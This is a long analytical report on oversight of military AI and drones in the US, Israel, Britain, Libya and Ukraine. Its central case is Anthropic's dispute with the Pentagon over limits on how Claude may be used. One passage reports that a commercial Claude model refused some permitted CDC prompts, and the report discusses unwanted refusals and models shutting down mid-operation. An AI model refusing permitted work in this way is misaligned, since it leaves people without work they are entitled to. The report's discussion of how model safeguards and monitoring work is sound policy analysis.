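Anthropic limited the Pentagon's use of Claude through its usage policy, a list of permitted and prohibited uses that customers agree to follow. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The military often used Claude through other contractors' platforms, and those contractors agreed to the policy. If Anthropic found out that a user had broken it, the company could complain, refuse to renew the agreement or go to court. Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" in the order, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. People who know about a breach in a classified operation may be committing a crime if they tell the supplier.

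A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests. The refusals go with the model onto a classified network, where they work even if nobody from the company is watching. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The Pentagon used dedicated models called Claude Gov and tested each new one before approving it, which gave it a chance to find unwanted refusals.

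Refusals also depend on the information in the request. Suppose an analyst asks a model to rank 40 vehicles by how likely they are to be rocket launchers. The request does not indicate whether an officer will study the list or a program will send it straight to a group of drones. Secrecy makes this problem worse because users have good reasons to leave the purpose out of the prompt.

Monitoring software can look for harmful activity while people use a model, and on the commercial version of Claude it can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, it only gives each prompt a risk score. The Pentagon could use the scores to check on its own staff, but Anthropic cannot see them, so they do not help the company enforce limits on use.

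Some of a supplier's employees may have security clearances, but a clearance alone would not give them access to every operation or special access program. If a cleared engineer learned that a model was selecting targets without human approval, the engineer could report it to Pentagon officials but not to uncleared colleagues, who might include the executives responsible for enforcing the contract.

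### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026 American special operations forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the military used Claude in the operation, but does not describe what Claude did. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a data company that supplies software to the military, about the role of Anthropic's technology.

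Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about a sensitive operation abroad had raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use of its technology. Judge Lin found nothing in the government's records to show whether the executive had been asking about Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else.

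This episode shows a basic weakness in relying on suppliers for oversight. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its product has to ask, and the Pentagon treated the question as a reason for distrust. Officials may have had a legitimate security concern if a supplier was asking a contractor about a secret raid. But Michael wrote in his own memo that the contractor's agreement "clearly permitted" the use, so the executive had not tried to enforce either of the disputed limits.

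The war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while the Pentagon was still using Claude during the phase-out. Claude sorted and analysed information as part of Palantir's Maven Smart System. The American military confirmed it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

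An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that officials partly blamed the deaths on outdated intelligence and excessive reliance on AI, and that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the school strike, according to The Next Web.

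Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, so Amodei's answer is believable, but he also cannot be basing his statement that a human makes the final decision on the company's own monitoring of the strikes. The Pentagon could check whether anyone had used Claude to analyse the school or the surrounding area, if it kept the necessary records. It had not published the findings of its investigation by late November.

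### Planning software and drone software

The dispute concerned a general-purpose language model, which is very different from the software that guides most armed drones. That software usually runs on a small onboard computer, where it recognises shapes in camera images and adjusts the flight path many times a second. A language model in a planning system might summarise intelligence reports, suggest targets or draft orders for people to review. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading general-purpose model, in an autonomous weapon system. Anthropic's limits therefore had no known effect on weapons such as Roadrunner or LUCAS.

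A language model could still become part of an autonomous weapon if it did the job of the targeting software in the valley team's tent and sent drones to targets without anyone's approval. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would presumably cover this, but it probably would not apply if an officer approved each of Claude's suggestions, however quickly. So the limit that caused the dispute seems not to have restricted the kind of targeting support the military was already using in Iran.

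### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of something the military depends on.

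The limits also pose a practical risk. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of them. A commander with missiles approaching a base could not wait for the company to answer. The appeals court majority warned of a similar risk, with "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

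Anthropic's best reply is that refusing to sell a product for one purpose does not give it a veto over military decisions. The Pentagon could buy another model, as it has now done, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic also could not have switched off a deployed model if a commander had ignored its terms. This reply is weaker when the supplier's product is already inside many military systems and takes months to remove. But the Pentagon can reduce that problem by keeping a second supplier ready, without requiring every company to accept every lawful use.

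Anthropic's own argument is mainly about reliability. Language models can behave in ways their developers did not intend, and this is more dangerous when they act with little supervision. Amodei said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but argued that today's leading models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous ones.

Two judges who ruled against Anthropic made remarks supporting this view. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They were explaining why the Pentagon might reasonably distrust Claude, but the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. So if unpredictability justifies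 keeping Claude off the Pentagon's computers, it also justifies not letting a replacement model choose whom to kill.

The Pentagon can answer that reliability depends on the task. A model unfit to select targets in a town might be good enough to defend a ship against drones over open sea, where there are few bystanders and little time. The Pentagon can test a model for each use, whereas Anthropic, which cannot see the uses, applied one rule to all of them. This is the strongest reply to Anthropic's position, but it depends on thorough, independent testing, and Hegseth has cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half.

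### Why a contract cannot replace a law

Anthropic's limits applied only to users of its own models, which the Pentagon replaced within eight months. The parties could also change the terms in private. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and another company might give up all of its own for a large enough order. Civilians harmed by a strike have no obvious way to enforce a usage policy. Hegseth's objection to unelected executives making such decisions also had some merit, even if it did not justify the punishment.

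The designation may make other suppliers less willing to set limits. Trade associations representing government contractors told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

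A law could apply the same limits to every supplier and to software that the military writes itself. As of April, Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability, and the Senate committee's proposed rules for autonomous weapons are not yet law. Until Congress acts, "any lawful use" excludes very little where autonomous weapons are concerned, because no American statute bans fully autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic made a similar argument about surveillance, saying that AI allows the government to do things that existing law was not written to address.

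Contracts could still support a law by preserving evidence. A supplier could require the Pentagon to keep prompts, answers and risk scores, and to let a cleared government inspector examine them after a strike that killed civilians. The supplier would learn nothing about the operation, and commanders would not need its permission. Anthropic could not have secured this alone, because the Pentagon could have chosen a competitor that did not ask for it. If Congress required the same records whichever supplier was used, the Pentagon could not avoid keeping them by switching suppliers.

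## Israel and the United Kingdom: military censorship and the special forces exemption

American weapons suppliers often keep quiet because a contract requires it. Israel and the United Kingdom rely more on rules that cover a whole subject, regardless of who signed the contract. An Israeli military officer can forbid a newspaper from printing a fact, and British law excludes special forces from the public's right to ask for government records.

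### Israel's armed drones before 2022

Israel's military censor is an officer whose powers come from emergency regulations that Britain issued in 1945, when it governed Palestine. Journalists must submit reports on many security subjects before publication, and the censor can cut or block them. In 1989 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the censor may ban a report only if it would almost certainly do real harm to security.

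Israel had operated armed drones for about three decades by 2022, according to J-Wire's *Now it's official* (2022). The Jerusalem Post reports that the foreign press had covered them for at least 20 years and American diplomatic cables had described them in detail, while the censor blocked Israeli journalists from doing the same. Israeli reporters often got around such bans by quoting "foreign reports". Censorship resulted in very little public discussion of the drones inside Israel, according to Middle East Forum's *Why Israel Waited until Now to Reveal Armed Drones*.

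The censor lifted the ban on 20 July 2022, having found "no impediment" to publishing the Israeli military's use of armed drones, as quoted in L'Orient Today's *Israel military admits it uses armed drones*. Israeli outlets could now name models, units and places. The Jewish Press (2022) described the Hermes 450, which costs about $2 million and can fly for 20 hours. It reported that artillery units as well as the air force had used drones in Gaza, Syria and Lebanon, and that a drone had struck a Hamas observation post the day before the announcement.

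The usual explanation for the ban was that it preserved a tactical advantage. That makes sense for the early years, when a fighter who saw a surveillance drone overhead might not have known it could fire. By 2022 any such advantage had long gone. Zitun reports in *Israel admits to use of attack drones after years of ambiguity* that the censor concluded publication would not affect the military's capabilities. Since the same facts had been in foreign newspapers for two decades, it is hard to see what harm the ban was preventing in, say, 2015.

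Ambiguity may also have helped Israel diplomatically. L'Orient Today mentions foreign reports of Israeli drone strikes in Lebanon and Iran that Israel never confirmed, and a government is under less pressure to retaliate for a strike that Israel has not confirmed. But Israel could have declined to confirm particular strikes without banning its press from reporting that the drones existed. The ban also disadvantaged Palestinians, who had accused Israel of using armed drones in targeted killings, because until 2022 the army did not admit to having a drone that could have carried one out.

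The 2022 decision allowed journalists to publish but did not require the army to answer their questions. In *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024), the American broadcaster NPR reported that the military had not responded to repeated questions about whether it used such drones. Israel was also keeping foreign journalists from reporting independently in Gaza, so they could not easily look for evidence themselves.

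Israeli journalists have since published a good deal about newer technology. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call cited six unnamed intelligence officers in an investigation of Lavender, software that helped produce lists of targets in Gaza. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, the Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence and rejected the published figures. Israelis could at least argue about those figures during the war, whereas armed drones went without official acknowledgement for their first three decades.

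### Sales to unnamed countries

Israeli arms makers depend on exports, and publicly traded ones must report large contracts. Elbit Systems, which makes the Hermes 450, is listed in Tel Aviv and New York. It often discloses a contract's value and length but describes the buyer only as an international customer or a country in a particular region. In November 2025 it announced a contract worth about $2.3 billion over eight years without naming the customer or the product. Investors can include that sum in a forecast, but they cannot judge how likely the customer is to go to war or come under an arms embargo.

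Israel's export control law of 2007 requires a company to get one licence from the Ministry of Defense to market a weapon abroad and another to deliver it. The ministry publishes yearly export totals by region and type of product, but no list of licences. The country's freedom of information law lets officials withhold anything that could harm security or foreign relations. Judges have sometimes imposed further secrecy. In 2017, for example, the Supreme Court heard a petition against arms sales to Myanmar and kept its ruling secret at the government's request.

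The Israeli government defends secrecy about arms sales by arguing that many buyers insist on it and would otherwise go elsewhere. Critics answer that Israelis cannot object to arming an abusive army if they do not know about the sale. The buyers' wishes are a better reason for secrecy before a deal than after the weapons have appeared in combat.

The Harop is a loitering munition made by the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries. In 2012 Israeli defence officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the company had agreed to sell Azerbaijan $1.6 billion worth of drones and air defence equipment. In April 2016 Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for four days over Nagorno-Karabakh, and people on the ground filmed an aircraft with the Harop's distinctive shape diving to attack. Armenian officials identified it as a Harop and blamed it for a strike on a bus that killed seven volunteers.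 That December Azerbaijan's president, standing beside Israel's prime minister, announced that his country had signed contracts for almost $5 billion of Israeli military equipment.

The film revealed who made the Harop and who bought it. An operator can use the Harop's camera to pick a target or call off an attack, but the film could not show whether anyone had looked at the bus before the attack.

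The Israeli government can stop a sale through the licensing system without the buyer being publicly named, as happened with Aeronautics, a smaller Israeli company. In August 2017 Israeli newspapers reported a complaint that Azerbaijan had asked the company's staff to demonstrate its Orbiter 1K loitering munition on an Armenian position. Aeronautics denied attacking live targets. It then told the Tel Aviv stock exchange that the ministry had suspended its permission to sell the drone to a "significant customer". It did not name the country, which shareholders had to infer from the newspaper reports.

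### The British exemption

Britain's Freedom of Information Act of 2000 lets anyone ask a public authority for its records. To withhold most military information, officials must weigh the harm from disclosure against the public interest in it. Section 23 of the Act, which lists the special forces alongside the intelligence agencies, gives them an absolute exemption, so officials do not have to weigh the public interest. The exemption covers anything that special forces supplied or that relates to them, even if another part of government holds it. Officials can also refuse to say whether such a record exists.

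The Act's definition of special forces covers the Special Air Service (SAS), the Special Boat Service and any unit temporarily under the operational command of the Director of Special Forces. If the Army lent the director a battery equipped with one-way attack drones for two months, information about its work in those months would probably be exempt, but similar information from the month before would be subject to the public interest test.

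Ministers also have a policy of not commenting on special forces. Parallel Parliament's *Special Forces* (2016), on a site that republishes parliamentary records, contains a question about how often the chairs of three committees had been briefed on special forces operations over ten years. The minister, Penny Mordaunt, mentioned a £2 billion investment in special forces but refused to discuss their personnel, equipment or activities. A yearly count of meetings in London would have been very unlikely to endanger soldiers. In October 2025 an MP asked what progress the government had made on enhancing special forces, as its defence review had promised. Parallel Parliament's *Special Forces* (2025) records that the minister who answered also declined to comment.

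These answers do not show whether British special forces have armed or one-way attack drones, so the official record is thin. Ministers would not confirm a purchase even if a manufacturer or newspaper reported it. Yet Britain does not treat armed drones in general as secret. The government's policy depends more on who flies the drone than on what kind of drone it is. In September 2015 the prime minister, David Cameron, told Parliament that a Royal Air Force drone had killed a British member of Islamic State in Syria.

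### Parliament's missing committee

No committee of Parliament has the power to examine special forces, as LSE (2019) noted in a comparison with the US Congress. The Defence Committee is the obvious candidate, but the Remote Warfare Programme, a British research project, told Parliament that the committee's members did not have sufficient permission to see classified material. A different committee oversees the intelligence agencies in private. Ceasefire's *What the Afghan data breach and superinjunction reveal* argues that the United States, France and Australia all have stronger parliamentary or independent oversight of their special forces than Britain does.

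The British government defends its silence about special forces on safety grounds. In 2016 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, said the security of personnel and equipment was critical to the high-risk missions that special forces carry out at short notice, according to UKPOL's *Emily Thornberry* (2016). Earl Howe, a defence minister in the House of Lords, said in a written answer reproduced by the charity HART that ministers decline to comment on any reports because, if they denied only the false ones, their silence would confirm the true ones. Howe considered this "entirely compatible" with parliamentary scrutiny, because ministers oversee the operations.

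The first part of the argument is a sound basis for answering questions in public. The second part confuses ministers' job of running the special forces with Parliament's job of checking ministers, which Parliament cannot do if they refuse to answer. The risk of leaks also does not explain why special forces need less scrutiny than the intelligence agencies, which answer to a committee even though their secrets are at least as dangerous.

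*Strengthening parliamentary oversight of UK Special Forces* (Lin and Thompson, 2024) proposed a specialised committee, a looser "no comment" policy and changes to the law to help investigators. *Accountability and Oversight of UK Special Forces* (Bozkurt, Ciucci and colleagues, 2023), a study conducted with a cross-party group of parliamentarians, found that the special forces' roles were expanding and listed overstretch among its concerns. This suggests that scrutiny has become more necessary since ministers adopted the "no comment" policy.

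### The rules on AI in British weapons

The UK government's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turns this policy into instructions for all the ministry's staff. It describes the aim as "meaningful human control", which people exercise through context-appropriate involvement. JSP 936 does not list acceptable or forbidden systems, on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does.

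A British commander might send the valley drone to hunt launchers on one road for 20 minutes. One official could reasonably call that context-appropriate involvement, because JSP 936 accepts limits on place, time and function as ways to contain risk. Another could insist that the phrase requires a person to look at each launcher before the drone dives. The British phrase therefore leaves about as much room for interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

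JSP 936 is more exact about documentation. For each agreed use, a project must record where people are involved and who is accountable, and review this if the use changes. It must also assess the effect on people in every mode of operation, so the team could not assess only the drone's supervised mode and then switch to the autonomous one. An investigator with access to these records could compare what the ministry approved with what the team did.

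The level of approval depends on a project's ethical risk rating. Critical risks need approval from the ministry's second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) or, exceptionally, from ministers. Moderate and minor risks can be approved within the organisation that runs the project. The rating measures the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so an organisation that overestimates its safeguards may give its own drone a low rating and keep the decision. JSP 936 singles out AI in "kinetic effects", broadly meaning weapons, for special attention, but staff must refer these projects to the ministry's AI policy unit only if the risk is high enough. Under the American Directive, approval depends on the type of weapon, and senior officials must approve any non-exempt weapon however safe its owner believes it to be.

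Special forces belong to the Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Defence Innovation and Cyber & Specialist Operations Command* (2025). Presumably, this command's responsible AI officer would have to make sure the rules were followed. Each major defence organisation must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. JSP 936 recommends an ethics manager and independent assurance for riskier projects but does not strictly require them, and the manager may hold another job in the same organisation.

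All these people work for the ministry or answer to it. JSP 936 says their work reassures ministers "and thereby" Parliament. This is plausible for an ordinary regiment, because an MP can ask the minister what the evidence shows. But if the MP asks about the SAS, the minister will decline to comment, so the assurance reaches ministers but not Parliament.

Two features of the rules matter more for special forces than for most units, because a small unit that needs a few drones within weeks has good reasons to use both, and few outsiders would notice. The first is that JSP 936 allows projects to depart from requirements they cannot meet, provided that they assess and manage the extra risk. The second is the process for urgent purchases. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that the panel discussed how this process might have to change for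 AI.

British special forces might also borrow an American drone on a joint mission. JSP 936 requires the responsible officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, but the United States might not share the test data or explain how the software selects targets. The Cove describes a related problem for Australian officers, who could have 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's software and not know whose standard applies.

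The UK's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* describes the existing legal, safety and regulatory checks as "robust and effective". That may be true of testing and safety engineering. It is less certain whether the Ministry of Defence can investigate its own special forces, and a judge has spent almost four years examining that question.

### The Afghanistan inquiry

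The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan is examining allegations that SAS soldiers executed men and children during raids between mid-2010 and mid-2013, and that others covered up the killings. The government set up the inquiry in December 2022, after two court cases and a BBC investigation that reported 54 suspicious killings by one SAS unit in six months. Although the allegations don't involve drones, they illustrate the risk of relying on another part of the same ministry as the main check on a secret unit.

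Military police examined 675 allegations about British operations in Afghanistan, including unlawful killings and abuse of detainees, in an investigation called Operation Northmoor. They closed it in 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution, while investigators were still interviewing Afghan witnesses. Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable who reviewed the case for the inquiry, found in a preliminary report that the police had missed chances to secure evidence and called the closure "inappropriate and premature", according to Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up*. He had a higher opinion of a separate investigation into the shooting of a boy and three teenagers, which led to referrals, although prosecutors decided there was too little evidence for charges.

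The inquiry has had problems with records too. In September 2026 the ministry admitted a "regrettable failure" after 97 million files came to light (Overton, 2026, *MoD admits 'regrettable failure' after 97 million files discovered*). By then the inquiry had cost £58 million and published no findings (Overton, 2026, *Afghan Special Forces inquiry has cost £58m*). A drone's targeting log would help a similar inquiry only if someone had kept it and could still find it more than ten years later.

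The Ministry of Defence has made one exception to its silence on special forces, confirming during the inquiry that the allegations concern them. It insisted that its policy was otherwise unchanged. Some hearings are public and others closed, which suggests that a judge can examine such units without exposing everything about them.

### Proposals since 2025

John Healey, then defence secretary, wanted any reform of special forces oversight to wait until the inquiry ended, Ceasefire reports. Waiting makes some sense, because the findings could show which checks failed. But nobody disputes that Parliament lacks a suitable committee, and it could set one up before the inquiry establishes the facts of individual shootings. Healey's successor, Wes Streeting, has concentrated on the soldiers. In November 2026 he said that they "live under a cloud" and worry about persecution, and promised to put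 this right, according to MercoPress' *UK Defense minister admits Special Forces under mounting pressure and legal scrutiny* (2026).

The Armed Forces Bill gave Parliament an opportunity to act on special forces oversight, but none of the amendments that members of the House of Lords had proposed for its committee stage by 23 July addresses the subject (UK Parliament, *Armed Forces Bill*, 2026). One amendment would reduce outside scrutiny of all British forces by barring human rights claims over operations abroad.

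The oversight of nuclear spending offers a more promising model. In June 2026 the Defence Nuclear Enterprise (2026), the organisation that runs Britain's nuclear programmes, announced that the government would seek a new House of Commons committee to examine its spending. The prime minister would appoint the members, and the committee would work under special controls because of the secrecy involved. The announcement does not mention special forces, but if MPs can examine spending on nuclear weapons in private, it is hard to argue that they could not do the same for a few dozen drones. Such a committee could read the yearly AI assurance statement for the special forces' command and ask which weapons it covered, without hearing about any current mission.

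### One drone in three countries

If American, Israeli and British special forces each bought the valley drone from a manufacturer in their own country, without classifying the purchase itself, American public records would probably contain the most detail, perhaps including the buyer's name and the price. An American newspaper could also print whatever its reporters found. In Britain the same details would be exempt from disclosure, and in Israel the censor could block a newspaper's report if publishing it met the court's test of harm.

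The Israeli and British systems would reveal some things that the American one tends to hide. An Israeli editor who had to drop the story would know that an official had forbidden it and could challenge the decision in court, whereas Anduril's customers and competitors never learned who decided that the company could not name SOCOM, or why. In Britain, if the drone killed civilians and the government set up another public inquiry, a judge could question soldiers, police and officials, partly in public, and publish the findings. The reports that American law requires about autonomous weapons go to congressional committees, which need not publish them. However, a British inquiry begins only if the government agrees to it, and the current one started nine years after the last raids it covers.

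## Libya in 2020 and Operation Spiderweb in 2025: what outsiders could verify about autonomy

Outsiders who want to know whether a drone chose its own target in a foreign war have to rely on wreckage, pictures and the word of the people who launched it. They cannot order soldiers and officials to hand over records, as a British judge can. In 2021 UN investigators reported that drones able to attack without a link to an operator had taken part in Libya's civil war. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used drones to strike bomber bases inside Russia, and said that software had taken control of some of the drones after they lost their signal. Outsiders have since learned a good deal about both attacks, including who supplied the drones used in Libya and roughly how many Russian aircraft burned, but they still cannot tell whether software selected any of the targets.

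### The sentences behind the Libya headlines

In early 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government in Tripoli was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The UN Security Council had banned arms deliveries to the country, and a panel of independent experts looked for violations. Its report (UN Panel of Experts on Libya, 2021) describes an offensive that the government began on 27 March 2020 with Turkish weapons and advisers. The weapons included the Kargu-2, a four-rotor loitering munition from the Turkish company STM.

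The 548-page report discusses the Kargu-2 in a few sentences. The Panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops, and gave the Kargu-2 as an example. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

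Some headlines went further. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* added "with no human input". Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) was more careful and noted that the Panel had not specified whether anyone was killed.

The headlines went well beyond what the Panel wrote. The "or" in its account means that larger drones such as the Bayraktar TB2, which crews fly remotely, may have hit the convoys. The phrase about data connectivity describes what the weapons were set up to do without a link, not a particular flight on which one did it. On a plain reading, the only "significant casualties" in this part of the report are Haftar's air defence vehicles. The Panel does not identify the operators of the Kargu-2s, who could have been Turkish advisers or the government's own fighters.

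Even the date of the attack is uncertain. News reports say March 2020, but that is when the offensive started. In its list of embargo violations, the Panel says it identified the Kargu-2 on 27 May and names Turkey as responsible for the delivery.

The Panel based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank papers, social media and its own analysis. It cited no separate source for the sentence about programming. A one-page annex on the drone supports the finding that Turkey had delivered it. The UN declined to comment on the report, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. There is therefore good evidence that Kargu-2s reached Libya, and it is plausible that they were used against retreating troops, but the Panel did not establish that one attacked on its own.

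### What the manufacturer said

According to KPBS (2021), the Kargu-2 could operate both autonomously and manually, and STM had promoted its "machine learning" and "real-time image processing" before the controversy. After the Panel's report, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM's chief executive told the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button.

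Both claims could be true if "autonomous" in the advertising meant the drone flies itself and follows a target someone has picked. But a company has reasons to exaggerate to buyers what its software can do, and to play it down once the news is about "killer robots". STM may also have supplied Libya with a different version from the one it advertised. The company or the Turkish government could settle much of this by letting an independent engineer examine the software, but neither is known to have done so.

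In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues that the main legal question is whether the drone could tell fighters from civilians, regardless of whether a person or a machine made the final choice. He thinks the argument over whether a robot has killed for the first time misses this question. A commander can largely avoid the problem of telling fighters from civilians by sending the drone only where civilians are unlikely to be. It is harder to comply with the ban on attacking people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, because retreating troops are likely to include some with such wounds, and a camera may not recognise an internal injury.

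Nasu is right that a drone can break the law with or without an operator, but an investigator still needs to know whether it had one. If a Kargu-2 dived on a wounded man, the investigator should question whoever was watching the video or, if nobody was, the commander who decided where the drone could search and the people who approved the software.

### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 small quadcopters took off from cabins on the backs of lorries near several Russian air bases and flew at parked aircraft. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) called the attack Operation Spiderweb. The main targets were bombers that launch cruise missiles at Ukraine. The service's head, Vasyl Maliuk, told journalists that 117 drones took part, according to Online.UA's *The SSU shared new details of the unique special operation "Web*. In a television interview that the service summarised in *‘Spider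 Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, he said the SBU had delivered 150 drones.

Drones that never took off may account for the difference. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reported that the attackers also planned to hit a fifth base, Ukrainka, but the munitions exploded on the way there.

The service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. A senior NATO official estimated that 40 were damaged, including at least 10 to 13 destroyed, according to Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025). American officials put both figures lower in Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). *Delving into “Operation Spider’s Web”*, by Tochnyi, a group that analyses public sources, compared satellite images with the published video. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025)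 drew on officials' statements and several such analyses.

| Source | Aircraft hit or attacked | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | 41 | Sometimes describes all 41 as destroyed |
| NATO official | 40 | At least 10–13 |
| US officials | Up to 20 | Around 10 |
| Tochnyi | 25 | 12 |
| Liang | No separate count | About 12 |

Estimates of the number of aircraft destroyed agree fairly well, at about a dozen. Liang lists the likely losses as seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 transport. A Ukrainian official put the number at at least 13, according to TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025). The Russian defence ministry admitted only that "several aircraft" had caught fire and said its forces had repelled most of the attacks, DW (2025) reported.

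Most of the disagreement is about damage. A satellite image shows a burnt-out bomber clearly, but it may not show shrapnel holes in a wing. Clouds covered some of the bases, and radar images, which can be taken through clouds, show less detail. Russian crews also cleared away wreckage and moved other aircraft into the gaps.

Some hits mattered less than others. Two A-50 radar planes in the service's video may already have been out of use, because at least one seemed to lack engines, and Tochnyi found moss growing on some of the Tu-22M3s.

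### When the drones lost their signal

Three days after the attack, Ukraine's Security Service said that operators had flown the drones, but that some drones lost their signal and switched to artificial intelligence, which followed a planned route. The warhead then went off automatically when the drone reached its target, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Security Service posts video of Operation Spider's Web* (2025). TWZ's translation of the statement refers to a "specifically designated target", but TWZ could not confirm the account.

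If the statement is accurate, software flew some of the drones and set off their charges, but a person had already chosen what they would hit. Maliuk's briefing fits this. Each operator received a particular aircraft as a target, along with a model of the base and a route. President Volodymyr Zelensky also said there was one operator for each drone. If people chose the targets in advance, the drones would be semi-autonomous, even after they lost their link.

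But parked aircraft can move. If an operator's chosen bomber had taxied away just before the drone lost its signal, the drone might have dived at the empty spot, given up, or looked for another bomber. In the last case, software would have selected the target. The service has not said which its drones would have done. In its annual report (Security Service of Ukraine, 2025), it says it is also working on drones that can "independently track and strike targets" after losing contact with the pilot. That could mean following an aircraft the pilot has already marked, or finding one without the pilot.

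The published video appears to support the account of human control. In several clips the drones correct their course late and then too far, which Tochnyi's analysts reasonably attribute to a human pilot reacting to delayed video. However, Tochnyi found only 41 clips from 117 drones. A drone that has lost its link cannot send video, so the flights that software completed are the least likely to appear. Tochnyi thinks it more likely that some launch sites lost their connection altogether than that the 76 drones without clips switched to software.

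The service also had reasons both to overstate and to understate the drones' autonomy. Talk of artificial intelligence can worry an enemy, and Russian crews already lay tyres on their aircraft to confuse weapons that recognise targets by their appearance. Emphasising the human operators, however, reassures foreign governments that support Ukraine. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these motives whether the account is wrong, or in which direction.

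### One service from plan to strike

Ukraine's security service had people inside Russia who could move equipment, and it had developed its own air and sea drones during the war. Its special forces unit, Special Operations Centre "A", supplied the pilots. The service could therefore do all the work that most governments would divide in an operation like this, with an intelligence agency running the agents, a defence ministry buying the drones and a military unit flying them.

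Maliuk led the task force, which prepared for a year and a half. The people who built the drones and cabins did not know what they were for. Apart from Maliuk, only the president and one colleague in the service knew the full plan, according to Online.UA. No supplier had a contract to announce, and no budget book listed an outside buyer. SOCOM also buys and uses equipment, but it must follow the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons and send Congress some reports.

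The secrecy had an obvious justification, since a leak could have gotten the agents killed, and Russia could have moved the bombers within hours. The targets were also military aircraft on military bases, some already loaded with cruise missiles, so a software error was less likely to kill civilians there than over a town. Nor did the software have to judge whether a target was surrendering, as it might when attacking retreating soldiers.

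The political risks were larger. The Tu-95MS can carry nuclear weapons, and one American official told Reuters that the attack could harden Moscow's position in peace talks. Kyiv did not tell President Trump beforehand, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine struck fewer Russian bombers during Operation Spiderweb than estimated*.

The service reported that Zelensky "personally supervised" the operation. Maliuk said the president was in constant contact and pushed the service to move faster. An elected president was therefore responsible for the decision, which is a form of political control but not independent oversight, because Zelensky had also set the task.

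Ukrainian law provides for other checks. The service counts 11 existing forms of external oversight in *SSU is systematically fulfilling its obligations under Rule of Law Roadmap*. Few people knew the plan, so it is unlikely that any outside overseers examined the drones' software before the attack, though this is an inference. A dedicated parliamentary committee, which a study by the Agency for Legislative Initiatives (2025) calls the Special Oversight Committee, is due to start work only in the next parliament. Ukraine does not hold elections under martial law, so nobody knows when that will be.

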